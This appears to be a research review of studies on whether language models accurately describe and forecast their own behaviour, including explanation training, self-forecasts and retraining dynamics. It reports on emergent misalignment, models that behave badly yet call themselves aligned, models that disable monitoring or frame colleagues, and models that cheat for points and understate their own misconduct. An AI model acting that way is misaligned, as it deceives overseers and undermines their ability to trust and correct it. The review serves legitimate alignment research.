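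Nadaf presents evidence that a character of this kind exists in the model before any harmful training. The paper gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how its activations differed. Removing these differences throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding them to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so it may have blocked the training more generally. The results also cover only harmful answers, not the model's descriptions of itself.

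The models that behaved badly but called themselves aligned are a problem for this account. In preliminary tests, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions in the activations for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model. A model could therefore move far along one without moving much along the other. The account could still fit if models learn a deceitful character from insecure code, since such a character would deny being harmful. But the account would then be consistent with either answer, so a developer couldn't use it to predict which models will report honestly.

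In June 2026, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues tested the link in the other direction in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, examining whether training on a model's statements about itself can cause misalignment. They made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it to express unpopular tastes in art, then collected its statements about itself. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on those statements showed a slightly higher rate of misalignment than the model that had written them. Statements from the original GPT-4.1 did not have this effect.

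The increase came from scenarios that tested whether the model would disable monitoring or frame a colleague. In ordinary conversation, the copy was less misaligned than the model it learned from. Training a model to describe itself in a certain way can therefore change how it acts, as the shared-character account predicts.

The statements might also have passed on the misalignment regardless of what they meant. In subliminal learning, which Tagade and colleagues mention as a possible cause, a model picks up traits from text written by a similar model, even if the text seems unrelated to those traits. The experiment could have tested this by also training a copy on the misaligned model's writing about a neutral subject. It also used only one model, one kind of harmful training, and questions from a dataset about claims of consciousness.

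Tagade and colleagues think that harmful training breaks up the model's usual character instead of installing a bad one. When they asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many different kinds of answer and often failed to name their developer. The models also did little better than chance at distinguishing their own summaries from another model's. A broken-up character would explain self-ratings near the middle of the scale better than a consistently bad one would.

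GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception. It still correctly named its developer, although it too had become bad at recognising its own summaries. The result resembles that of the Qwen model that wrote insecure code and called itself aligned.

Repair training didn't have to address the original fault. Training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions or recognising its own summaries each cut GPT-4.1's average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, against 0.03 in the original model. If such varied training restores the model's usual character, its usual self-description might return too, even if some harmful habits remain.

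The reports that Plunkett's group collected are harder to explain by a general character, because knowing that an assistant is good or bad doesn't reveal how much the Macbeth it plays cares about ceiling height. Fine-tuning the same model on new random preference weights, then comparing its reports with both the old and new weights, would test whether self-reports follow an update with no moral content. The group did not run that test.

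## Explanations that follow behaviour during training

Researchers can test a model's explanation of a single answer by changing the part of the prompt that supposedly mattered. This is more direct than testing a model's claim to be harmless, which requires them to decide which answers count as evidence. In June 2026, Guo and colleagues trained models to predict the result of such a prompt change, using correct explanations they had collected before training began.

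The training changed some of the models' answers, so some of those explanations became wrong. On the affected questions, the models' explanations mostly fitted their new behaviour, although no training example had described it. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The result shows that self-reports can stay mostly accurate as the weights change, without new labels, at least while the model is still being trained to explain itself.

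### If the hint were removed

The main task, which Li's group had also used, was a multiple-choice question with "Hint: A" at the end. Suppose a model answers A with the hint and B without it. If the researchers show the model the question and ask, "If the cue were removed, how would the assistant's answer change?", the correct explanation is that the answer would change to B. If the model answers B both times, the correct explanation is that the answer would stay B. An explanation counts as right only if it is correct about both whether the answer would change and what it would be without the hint.

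Researchers can determine the correct explanation by running the model twice, without having to judge what it was thinking. They call this kind of explanation counterfactual because it concerns what the model would have done with a different prompt.

Models are bad at explaining their own behaviour without training for it. Li and colleagues chose questions so that a hint changed the answer about half the time, but Qwen3-8B without this training predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. Guo's group showed the model a few worked examples instead of training it, and it explained itself correctly only 14–18% of the time.

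Training on explanations can change the behaviour they describe. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, lists three options: regenerate the explanations during training, regenerate them at intervals, or keep the old ones and hope that behaviour doesn't change much. Guo and colleagues kept the old ones and measured what happened.

They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of three tasks:

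- **Hints.** They used all 14,042 questions from the test set of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and kept a tenth of them for testing.
- **Moral judgements.** The model read one of 24,966 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and decided whether the writer was at fault. The cue was an instruction that introduced the story as a post on Reddit. Without it, the story read as the user's own, and a model inclined to flatter might judge the writer more kindly.
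- **Refusals.** The model received a harmless or harmful request, along with a description of the user, such as a sex-education teacher or an assistant at a children's homework club. It had to predict whether it would comply or refuse without that description.

### A loss that never mentions current behaviour

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. Guo and colleagues used a loss with two parts:

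loss = average of −log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first part of the loss, cross-entropy, falls as the current model gives a higher probability, p(e | q), to the correct explanation e of the starting model's behaviour when asked a question q about a cue. These explanations stayed fixed throughout training.

The second part applies to ordinary prompts, x, and the answers to them, y. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose the starting model gave answer A a probability of 80% and answer B 20%, and the current model gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. At λ = 0, training does not penalise any change in the model's answers.

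Neither part of the loss compares the model's explanations with its current behaviour. A model that minimised both parts would act like the starting model and explain the starting model's behaviour. If its behaviour changes anyway, the loss does not reward it for explaining the change.

### Explanations that fitted the changed model

With λ set to 1, the trained model gave the same answers as the original model, both with and without the hint, on about 80% of the held-out hint questions. Its explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time (its Self score) and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time (its Orig score). The table shows how often its explanations matched its current behaviour on the questions where the trained and original models needed different explanations.

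| Task | Explanations that matched current behaviour where the two versions differed |
|---|---|
| Hints | 79% |
| Moral judgements | 82% |
| Refusals | 63% |

The refusal task was harder. The model wrote a full response, which a second model classified as a refusal or not, so the behaviour the first model had to predict was less clear-cut than a single letter. The training data also contained very few cases in which removing the description turned compliance into refusal, and the model never learned to give that explanation.

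Without the penalty, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. Behaviour also drifted much further. During training on hints, the share of questions with unchanged answers settled at about 86% with the penalty but fell to about 54% without it. Most of that drift occurred in the first 1,000 steps and affected the answers given with the hint.

To test whether the changed model's behaviour was simply easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the changed model's answers and explanations. This copy explained the changed model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself. The copy's explanations also fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted the changed model's behaviour.

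Explanations also fitted current behaviour better in Llama-3.1-8B, in Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion weights, and in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. These tests all used hints.

### How many of the labels have to be right

Holding a model near its old behaviour can help its explanations follow the new behaviour. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because the training explanations, or labels, must remain mostly true of the model as it changes. This is plausible because, while most labels are true, a model can produce them by working out its own answer, and training will strengthen that method. When many labels are false, the method often gives the wrong label, so training pushes the model to memorise the labels instead.

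To test this, the researchers first varied λ over five orders of magnitude. The effect appeared at about 0.005 and stayed roughly constant at higher values. Behaviour also became much closer to the original at about 0.005. But the labels described the original model, so this test couldn't show whether the effect required the model to stay close to its original behaviour or just to the labels.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest named a random wrong answer. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour, but when 60% or fewer were correct, they fitted neither well. The model's answers matched the original model's only about half the time throughout, so closeness to the original couldn't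 explain the difference.

The 70% threshold is unlikely to hold for other training runs. This experiment used five times the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At the usual rate, even many false labels did little damage, so the researchers could not find a threshold.

They also replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B, while keeping Qwen's behaviour close to where it started. The two models' correct explanations agreed in only 53% of cases. Even when every label came from Llama, Qwen's explanations matched its current behaviour better than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's. Their accuracy still fell, from a Self score of 88% to 69%.

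Guo and colleagues conclude that developers may be able to reuse one set of explanations for several similar models. But the 53% share of correct labels is below the threshold at which random errors destroyed the effect, so that share can't be the only thing that matters. The lower learning rate may explain the discrepancy. The kind of error may also matter, since Llama's labels were at least correct for a real model answering the same questions.

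### Nonsense questions and ordinary training data

The changes in behaviour described so far were side effects of the explanation training. Guo and colleagues next added other training data, without explanations, to the same run to see whether explanations would also follow changes from another source.

In one test, the model learned answers to invented questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen" under the "Lomar schema". No model could have learned these answers in pretraining. The model practised explaining its answers only on ordinary hint questions, but it correctly explained its behaviour on 90.5% of the invented questions it had learned and 79.8% of new ones. Another model, which had the same explanation training but never saw the invented questions, did no better than chance at explaining the first model's behaviour on them.

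The 79.8% is the more interesting result. On the new nonsense questions, the model nearly always followed the hint, which was one of the four options chosen at random, so its answer changed about three quarters of the time. By always predicting a change, a model could therefore predict whether its answer would change with about 75% accuracy. But it also had to name the answer it would give without the hint, and those answers were spread almost evenly over the four options. General knowledge of AI assistants could not supply that information. It most likely came from whatever process picks the model's answer when there is no hint.

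The other tests used four kinds of realistic training data. The researchers combined the hint task with real conversations between people and chatbots, or with conversations rewritten to sound warmer, which tends to make models agree with users more. They combined the refusal task with ordinary web pages, or with harmful requests followed by blunt refusals, which Qwen3-8B rarely gives.

In all four cases, the model's behaviour changed despite the penalty, and its explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. They also fitted its current behaviour better than the explanations of a model trained without the added data did. The added data had therefore changed the explanations along with the behaviour.

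Training on the mixture sometimes reduced general abilities. The model trained on hints and conversations lost no more than about two points on any test, but the model trained on refusals and web pages lost 6.7 points on TruthfulQA and about five on school mathematics problems.

### Do answers and explanations share a computation?

If a model explains itself by self-simulation, changing the process that produces its answer should also change its explanation. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones affect the output.

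They paired hint questions that had the same hint but needed different explanations: the hint changed the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied the activations at one layer and one position in the text from the first question's run into the second's, then measured how far the output moved:

shift = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Each term is the score the model gives to an output before it converts scores into probabilities. The source is the run that supplies the activations, and the target is the run that receives them. If the source score is 6, the target score is 2 and the patched score is 4, the shift is 0.5. A shift of 0 means the copying had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source score.

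The researchers measured this shift for both the model's answer and its explanation, at many layers and positions. In the model trained with the penalty, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, and the places that most affected the answer also most affected the explanation. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 before training.

The figure of 0.89 is for the answer given with the hint, but a correct explanation also has to name the answer given without it. The researchers repeated the test using the answer without the hint and found a correlation only when they copied from a question where the hint mattered to one where it didn't. They describe this version as noisier and don't explain the asymmetry, so the evidence is weaker for the answer without the hint, which is the harder part of the explanation.

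Copying activations also carries over other information about the first question. An explanation might change because the model is now partly processing a different question, even if the explanation doesn't depend on the model's answer. Finer tests can change one signal without changing anything else.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on single neurons. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B to report how active a particular neuron was at a particular point in a text. On ordinary text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with another, the reports often did not match the new value. For neurons in later layers, the reports were no better than chance unless the point was at the end of the text. The model had apparently learned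 to estimate the neuron's activity from other signals that usually rise and fall with it, which the researchers call causal bypass.

Including replaced values in the training mostly fixed the problem and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill didn't carry over to neurons or layers left out of the training.

A model can therefore get a high Self score even if its report doesn't depend on the thing it describes. Such a report could fail after an update that changes how the related signals vary together. The 0.89 correlation makes it unlikely that the reports in Guo's models don't depend at all on what they describe, but the dependence could still be only partial.

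### Two results that do not fit

Guo and colleagues report two findings against their own account. The first concerns the rank of LoRA adapters, which is the width of their thin tables and determines their size. They trained adapters of six ranks from 32 to 256 on the hint task, with the usual penalty. At ranks up to 80, explanations fitted current behaviour no better than original behaviour, and sometimes slightly worse. At rank 96, explanations began to fit current behaviour better, and this advantage grew with rank.

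Behaviour drifted at every rank, but less than when the researchers trained all the weights. Since small adapters left behaviour closer to the original, more of the labels should have remained true. The account predicts that the explanations would follow the change, but they didn't. This failure matters in practice because many developers use adapters of rank 64 or less.

The second finding is that the advantage widened at high learning rates, where behaviour drifted far from the original and many of the labels became false. Under the account, it should have disappeared there. The advantage was absent only at the lowest rate tested. High rates also made explanations less accurate overall, though accuracy fell faster for the original behaviour than for the current one.

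The gap between the Self and Orig scores may have widened partly because the model changed its behaviour on more questions. Suppose its explanations match the new behaviour on 79% of the changed questions and the old behaviour on the other 21%. If a fifth of the questions changed, the Self score will be about 12 points higher than the Orig score. If half changed, it will be 29 points higher, even though the model is no better at explaining its changed behaviour. The share of changed questions that the model explains correctly would be a better measure. But this effect doesn't explain why the advantage persisted through so much drift.

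Guo and colleagues suggest that large training steps may push the model to generate its explanations using the process that already produces its answers, but they haven't tested this. In the abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, they say that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar to the model's behaviour. In the full paper, they drop the word "only" and call their account incomplete, which fits the evidence better.

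### What happens when explanation training stops

In all these experiments, the explanation training ran alongside the training that changed the model's behaviour. Training on questions about cues continued throughout, and the penalty kept limiting the model's drift. The results don't show what would happen if a developer stopped the explanation training but kept updating the model.

Continued training more commonly includes no explanation data. For example, a company might release a model trained to explain itself, and a customer might then fine-tune it only on legal documents. Binder and colleagues tested GPT-4o after its self-prediction training had ended. Its predictions tracked the change in its behaviour after one small update, but models lost this ability after larger updates. Coupled explanations might last longer if they share most of their computation with ordinary answers, or they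 might disappear just as quickly.

Guo and colleagues do not report a direct test of this. They could run a simple one by stopping the explanation training on one of their models, continuing with the chatbot conversations alone, and calculating the Self and Orig scores every few hundred steps. The scores would show whether the explanations had come to fit only the original version of the model or neither version.

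The result is still useful to a developer who controls all of a model's training, because mixing in a fixed set of explanations would take much less work than measuring the model's behaviour again after every change. But Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single task with one kind of cue, so the developer would also need to know whether the skill extends to other questions.

### Explanations beyond planted hints

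Training a model to report its use of one kind of information can make it worse at reporting its use of other kinds. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model named information that mattered and how often it left out information that didn't. Guessing scores 0.50. Training on four kinds of information, including users' suggestions and retrieved passages, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, and the improvement partly carried over to kinds not used in training. Training on users' suggestions alone reduced accuracy on the other kinds.

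In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues released a much broader set of training data. They looked for surprising behaviour in models' responses to real users, rather than planting a cue. In one case, a model misread code because of two variable names. A stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out each case and ran 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each experiment, it edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. Each case cost about $1 to $2 to investigate.

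The researchers turned the experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 of these questions and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. The larger model had investigated itself, so its training didn't depend on a stronger model.

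They then tested both models on planted hints, which the training had never targeted. In one test, users added their own opinion to a Reddit story, and in the other, exam questions contained hints such as a professor's supposed answer. The table shows how often each model reported that removing the hint would change its answer, first when this was true and then when it was false. Opus 4.8 answered the same questions after reading the same conversations.

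| Model answering | User's opinion, true / false | Exam cues, true / false |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% / 9% | 83% / 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% / 12% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% / 0% | 19% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% / 0% | 45% / 1% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% / 3% | 62% / 3% |

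Training gave Qwen3-8B a real ability to tell when a cue had changed its answer and when it had not, especially when the cue was a user's opinion. The larger model also improved, but it still missed most of the cases in which a cue had changed its answer.

On new investigations of the original kind, both trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, so their self-knowledge was roughly what a capable outsider could infer from the conversation. This fits the earlier finding that Llama, trained on the same data, predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. Predictions based on such general patterns could go out of date after an update, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this.

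Answering yes-or-no questions is also easier than explaining a behaviour from scratch. Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write full reports explaining their behaviour. When the researchers then asked the models why they had given an answer, Qwen3.5-397B correctly mentioned or left out the hint 68% of the time, up from 59%. Qwen3-8B didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained models' reports helped weak models predict the effect of an edit but misled strong ones, because the reports were specific, confident and often wrong.

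In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between recognising an influence and mentioning it. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two models to identify whether an added word or opinion had changed their decision. For added words, the correlation between Llama-3.1-8B's answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54. The same models still tended to leave the influence out when they explained their decisions freely. Reinforcement learning that rewarded them for mentioning the influence only when it mattered worked better.

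Like Guo's group, Cheah and colleagues took their labels from the starting model, but they didn't measure how far behaviour drifted. They say in one place that they scored explanations against the trained model's current decisions, and in another that they used the original model's, so the reader can't tell whether the results are Self or Orig scores.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to keep the labels from becoming outdated by almost eliminating drift. The KL penalty that had protected Qwen3-8B's reasoning also kept its word probabilities about as close to the original model's as if its weights had only been stored at lower precision. The model's predictions became no more accurate, so outdated labels probably hadn't been limiting their accuracy.

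They suggest that developers could add this kind of training after all other training is complete. The model's behaviour would barely change, so the labels would remain true without being refreshed. This approach suits a finished model, but the labels may no longer be true after the next update. Guo's approach might suit a model that is still changing.

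## Models trained on records of their own behaviour

Guo's group trained models to explain single answers, for example by saying whether a hint had changed a choice. Developers often need to know about more general tendencies, such as how often a model drops a correct answer when a user objects. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) tested whether a model can learn to predict these tendencies from a record of its own behaviour. Models predicted their tendencies much better after fine-tuning on the record. But the fine-tuning also changed the tendencies, so a record that was correct when training began could be wrong by the time it ended.

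### Forecasts compared with measured rates

Blandfort and Pawar began with models that had not been trained on records of their own behaviour. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, exam knowledge, giving in to users, cheating for points, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by models working as agents. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three larger ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each larger model both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

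The researchers split each evaluation into conditions and measured a rate for each. In the test of giving in to users, each condition was an exam subject, and the rate was how often the model dropped a correct answer when the user insisted on a different one. The model then forecast its rate for every condition, and the researchers calculated the correlation between forecasts and measured rates. A model could score well even if all its forecasts were too low, as long as they were higher for the subjects where it gave in more often. A model that forecast the same rate for every condition scored zero, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it forecast that it would never give in.

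A model's forecast about itself can be right just because AI assistants behave alike. To check for this, the researchers asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also tested whether other models' forecasts about themselves predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The table shows the forecasts' average correlation with the first model's measured behaviour.

| What the models saw | First model, about itself | First model, about AI agents in general | Other models, about themselves |
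|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Showing the items improved the forecasts. With the items shown, self-forecasts did no better than general ones (difference −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03). The average of the other models' measured rates, which involves no questions to any model, reached 0.53.

This would mean little if models hardly differed, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular:

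share specific to the model = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 for exam knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 for breaking an airline's booking rules, so self-knowledge could have helped a lot to predict this behaviour. But the correlation between the models' forecasts and their behaviour was only 0.01 when they were given a description, and 0.11 when they saw how each task opened.

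In one smaller test, models predicted how a named model would do in different exam subjects. Five other models' predictions about Llama 3.3 correlated with its real results at between 0.29 and 0.50, while Llama's own predictions correlated at 0.07. When models were given records of their own past behaviour in the prompt, they scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 using the same records.

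Self-forecasts made with the items in view still added a little predictive value after the researchers accounted for the average behaviour of other models (partial correlation 0.12). This hints at knowledge specific to each model, but it could also come from reading the items well, which isn't self-knowledge. The larger models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller ones' (a difference of 0.02), though the interval, −0.12 to 0.17, leaves room for a modest improvement. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similarly weak link for personality traits, where higher self-ratings sometimes went with lower measured scores.

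### Forecasts that flatter the model

Models gave different forecasts for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description gave figures 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The difference was 9 points when models saw the items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher figures. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory, but they had already predicted that models would understate harmful behaviour.

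A small Gemini model understated its misconduct more when the prompt described it more clearly. The model forecast that it would cheat for points 75% of the time on average, but its forecast fell to zero when the prompt explained that this meant choosing a wrong answer to score more.

Asking a model what "you" would do seems to prompt a statement of principle. When asked this, a model often answered that it would not do such a thing and gave a figure of exactly zero, but it estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. When the researchers rewrote the description of the situation in the third person, forecasts were about equally poor for both questions, with correlations of 0.07 for "you" and 0.06 for a typical assistant.

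### Descriptions that another model cannot follow

Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, used another method to look for specific content in self-descriptions. They had ten models describe themselves, gave each description to other models as instructions, and tested whether those models made the same choices as the writer on 110 two-option questions. A score of 1 meant identical choices. A fresh copy of the writer scored 0.979, and a different model scored about 0.89 before reading any description.

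The descriptions produced no gain on average, whether they ran to 100 words or 2,000. Other models could imitate the writer when given a list of its actual answers, which raised their scores to between 0.955 and 0.960. They could also follow a prose description. When the researchers told a model to adopt invented preferences and then describe itself, its description conveyed those preferences to other models almost as well as the original instructions did.

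A description can be true and still fail this test, for example by leaving out whatever the 110 questions covered. But the result fits the idea that models describe assistants in general. When the model that wrote a description was given it to read, its choices matched its usual ones less closely (0.918, down from 0.979). A self-report in the prompt can therefore change the behaviour it describes, even when the weights stay fixed.

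### Training on a measured tendency

For their fine-tuning experiments, Blandfort and Pawar wanted a tendency that differs between models, because a model could learn a shared one as general knowledge. They chose the acquiescence gap, which measures how far a model leans towards saying yes. For example, in a set of questions about wanting more power, "yes" might be the power-seeking answer to half and "no" to the rest. A model that gives the power-seeking answer to 70% of the first half and 40% of the second has a gap of 0.30. The gaps of different models were barely related.

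The questions came from an Anthropic collection of 151 categories. Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 similar questions the model would answer "yes". The correct reply was the model's own measured rate, such as "83". The researchers trained LoRA adapters on four models and kept 40 categories for testing. They then measured each model's behaviour again to compare its new forecasts with its behaviour before and after training.

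| Model | Drift in the gap | Before training, fit to own behaviour | After training, fit to old behaviour | After training, fit to new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 |

The last two columns correspond to Orig and Self scores but are correlations instead of percentages. All four models became much better at forecasting their own gaps. Llama's behaviour changed most, by about 27 percentage points, but its forecasts fitted the new behaviour far better than the old. Qwen's forecasts fitted its old behaviour better. For Gemma and DeepSeek, the two correlations differ by less than 0.01, as expected, since their behaviour hardly changed.

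This does not fit well with the researchers' summary, in which they write that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be and that accuracy against the training record overstates self-knowledge. Among these models, that clearly holds only for Qwen. Scoring Llama against its old record would have understated its knowledge of its new behaviour. Llama's 0.934 also comes from only 100 items, and the extra noise probably lowered it.

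DeepSeek's behaviour drifted least, but its forecasts fitted the training record worst. Qwen's drifted more than twice as much, and its forecasts fitted best. These results don't match the paper's claim that forecasts come closer to the training record when behaviour moves less. The gap between how well forecasts fit the recorded behaviour and how well they fit the current behaviour does grow with drift, from 0.006 in DeepSeek to 0.198 in Llama. That is almost unavoidable, since forecasts can't fit two versions very differently unless the versions differ.

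A correlation also ignores the overall level. If training had raised every gap by 0.2, forecasts of the old gaps would have correlated just as strongly with the new ones. The table therefore shows that Llama's forecasts ranked the categories well, but not whether the forecast values were accurate.

Llama's forecasts may have followed its behaviour, as the explanations in Guo's experiments did under a penalty on behavioural change. Its behaviour may also have moved towards the forecasts. Training a model to state that it says "yes" to most questions of some kind might make it say "yes" to them more often, and Tagade's group found that training on self-descriptions can change behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on another model's record would help to separate these possibilities. If Llama began to behave more like the other model, training on the statements would be changing its behaviour.

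### A gain that came partly from being more typical

On the nine original evaluations, self-reports improved most clearly on demographic bias, where the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models, which doesn't depend on Gemma's self-reports, also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12. Fine-tuning had made Gemma more typical and so easier to predict. Blandfort and Pawar subtracted the second rise from the first and treat the remaining gain of 0.29 as specific to the model.

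By the same calculation, the gain was 0.14 for DeepSeek, 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen. The Llama and Qwen figures deserve little weight because, in a fuller set of results, the researchers' filter excluded both models' behaviour on this evaluation as too unreliable to score.

Another version of the training taught models only how they differ from others. The question described a typical language model and asked how many more or fewer times the model being trained would say "yes", with answers such as "−17". Llama and DeepSeek again became better at forecasting their own gaps. Llama's score rose from 0.47 to 0.84 and DeepSeek's from −0.12 to 0.58. On demographic bias, this version raised Gemma's specific gain to 0.40 but produced no specific gain for DeepSeek.

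### Each round can make its own record obsolete

The obvious remedy for an outdated record is to measure the model again and train on the new figures. But that training may change the behaviour too. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem and write one round of training as:

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behaviour(M))

M₀ is the original model, and G(M) is the model produced by training M₀ on a record of model M's behaviour. The process reaches a fixed point when G(M) behaves as M did, because the record then also describes G(M).

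Behaviour will settle if every round shrinks the change by at least a fixed proportion. If dₜ is the size of the change in round t, the condition is:

dₜ₊₁ ≤ q × dₜ, where q is less than 1

Blandfort and Pawar ran one round, so they measured the first change for each model but could not estimate q. If, for illustration, the drift halved each round, Llama's 0.269 would fall below 0.01 after five more rounds. If each round removed only a tenth of the drift, that would take 32 rounds. If q were 1 or more, the drift might never shrink, and a developer could keep measuring and retraining without the records ever matching the model's current behaviour.

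If a model's behaviour stopped changing from one round of training to the next, its forecasts of that behaviour could still be inaccurate, because it might have learned its record badly. DeepSeek's behaviour changed the least of the four models in a single round, by only 0.042, but its forecasts were the worst fit to its behaviour both before and after training.

The formula restarts from the original model in every round, which could matter a great deal. Suppose that fine-tuning on any record of this kind raises every gap by 0.2. Training the original model on its first record would then raise the gaps by 0.2, and training it on the second record would produce the same gaps, so the second record would be correct. A developer who instead kept training the changed model, as in continual learning, might add another 0.2 every round.

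Experiments on other traits support this concern. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism and then trained them repeatedly on their own output. When each round of supervised fine-tuning restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level or faded, in some runs over 20 rounds. The researchers also used preference training, rewarding answers like the latest model's over answers like the original's. Traits grew reliably when each round continued from the last, but mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original model. They did not ask the models to predict their own behaviour.

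Small details of the training can also affect whether a model settles. In theory, training a model on exact samples of its own answers should leave it unchanged on average. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that a standard loop, which excluded the least likely words and trained on each answer twice, made the model's answers steadily less varied, with entropy falling by 60% in four rounds. With exact samples and a single pass, entropy stayed flat. Even then, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions changed, so a developer who tracks only one measure could wrongly conclude that a model has settled.

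### What the theory of retraining requires

Researchers have studied a similar loop called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is about. A bank that predicts a customer will default might charge that customer more interest, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the new data, the predictions change again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out in *Performative Prediction* when such retraining converges. In Blandfort and Pawar's case, the model changes its own behaviour rather than a customer's, but each model still shapes the data used to train the next.

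The main theorem limits how far apart two successive models can be:

next change ≤ (εβ/γ) × previous change

The sensitivity ε is how much the data change when the model's parameters change. The smoothness β limits how sharply the slope of the training error can change with the data or the parameters, and the curvature γ is how strongly the error pulls the parameters towards a single best setting. The ratio εβ/γ corresponds to q. With β = 4 and γ = 1, a sensitivity of 0.1 makes each change at most 0.4 times the last, so retraining settles. A sensitivity of 0.3 gives 1.2, so retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle.

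Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which retraining never settles. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes a case with no stable point. Something similar could happen to a model trained on records of its own behaviour if a record of frequent agreement made it disagree more, and a record of frequent disagreement made it agree more.

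The theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model will settle, because it requires the training error to have a single well-defined lowest point, and the error of a large neural network generally doesn't have one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the guarantee is lost if any one of the three assumptions fails. The model may still settle, but a developer would have to run the rounds of retraining to find out.

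More recent theory suggests how few rounds might be enough to tell. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that outcomes depend partly on something the model can't influence, s, and partly on the current predictions, f:

next f = (s + βf) / (1 + δ)

In this formula, β is the strength of the feedback and δ is a penalty on large predictions. Retraining settles if the size of β is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it settle, though the penalty also changes the final value. With s = 10, β = 1.2 and no penalty, predictions that start at 0 go to 10, 22 and 36.4 and keep growing. With δ = 1, they go to 5, 8 and 9.8 and settle at 12.5.

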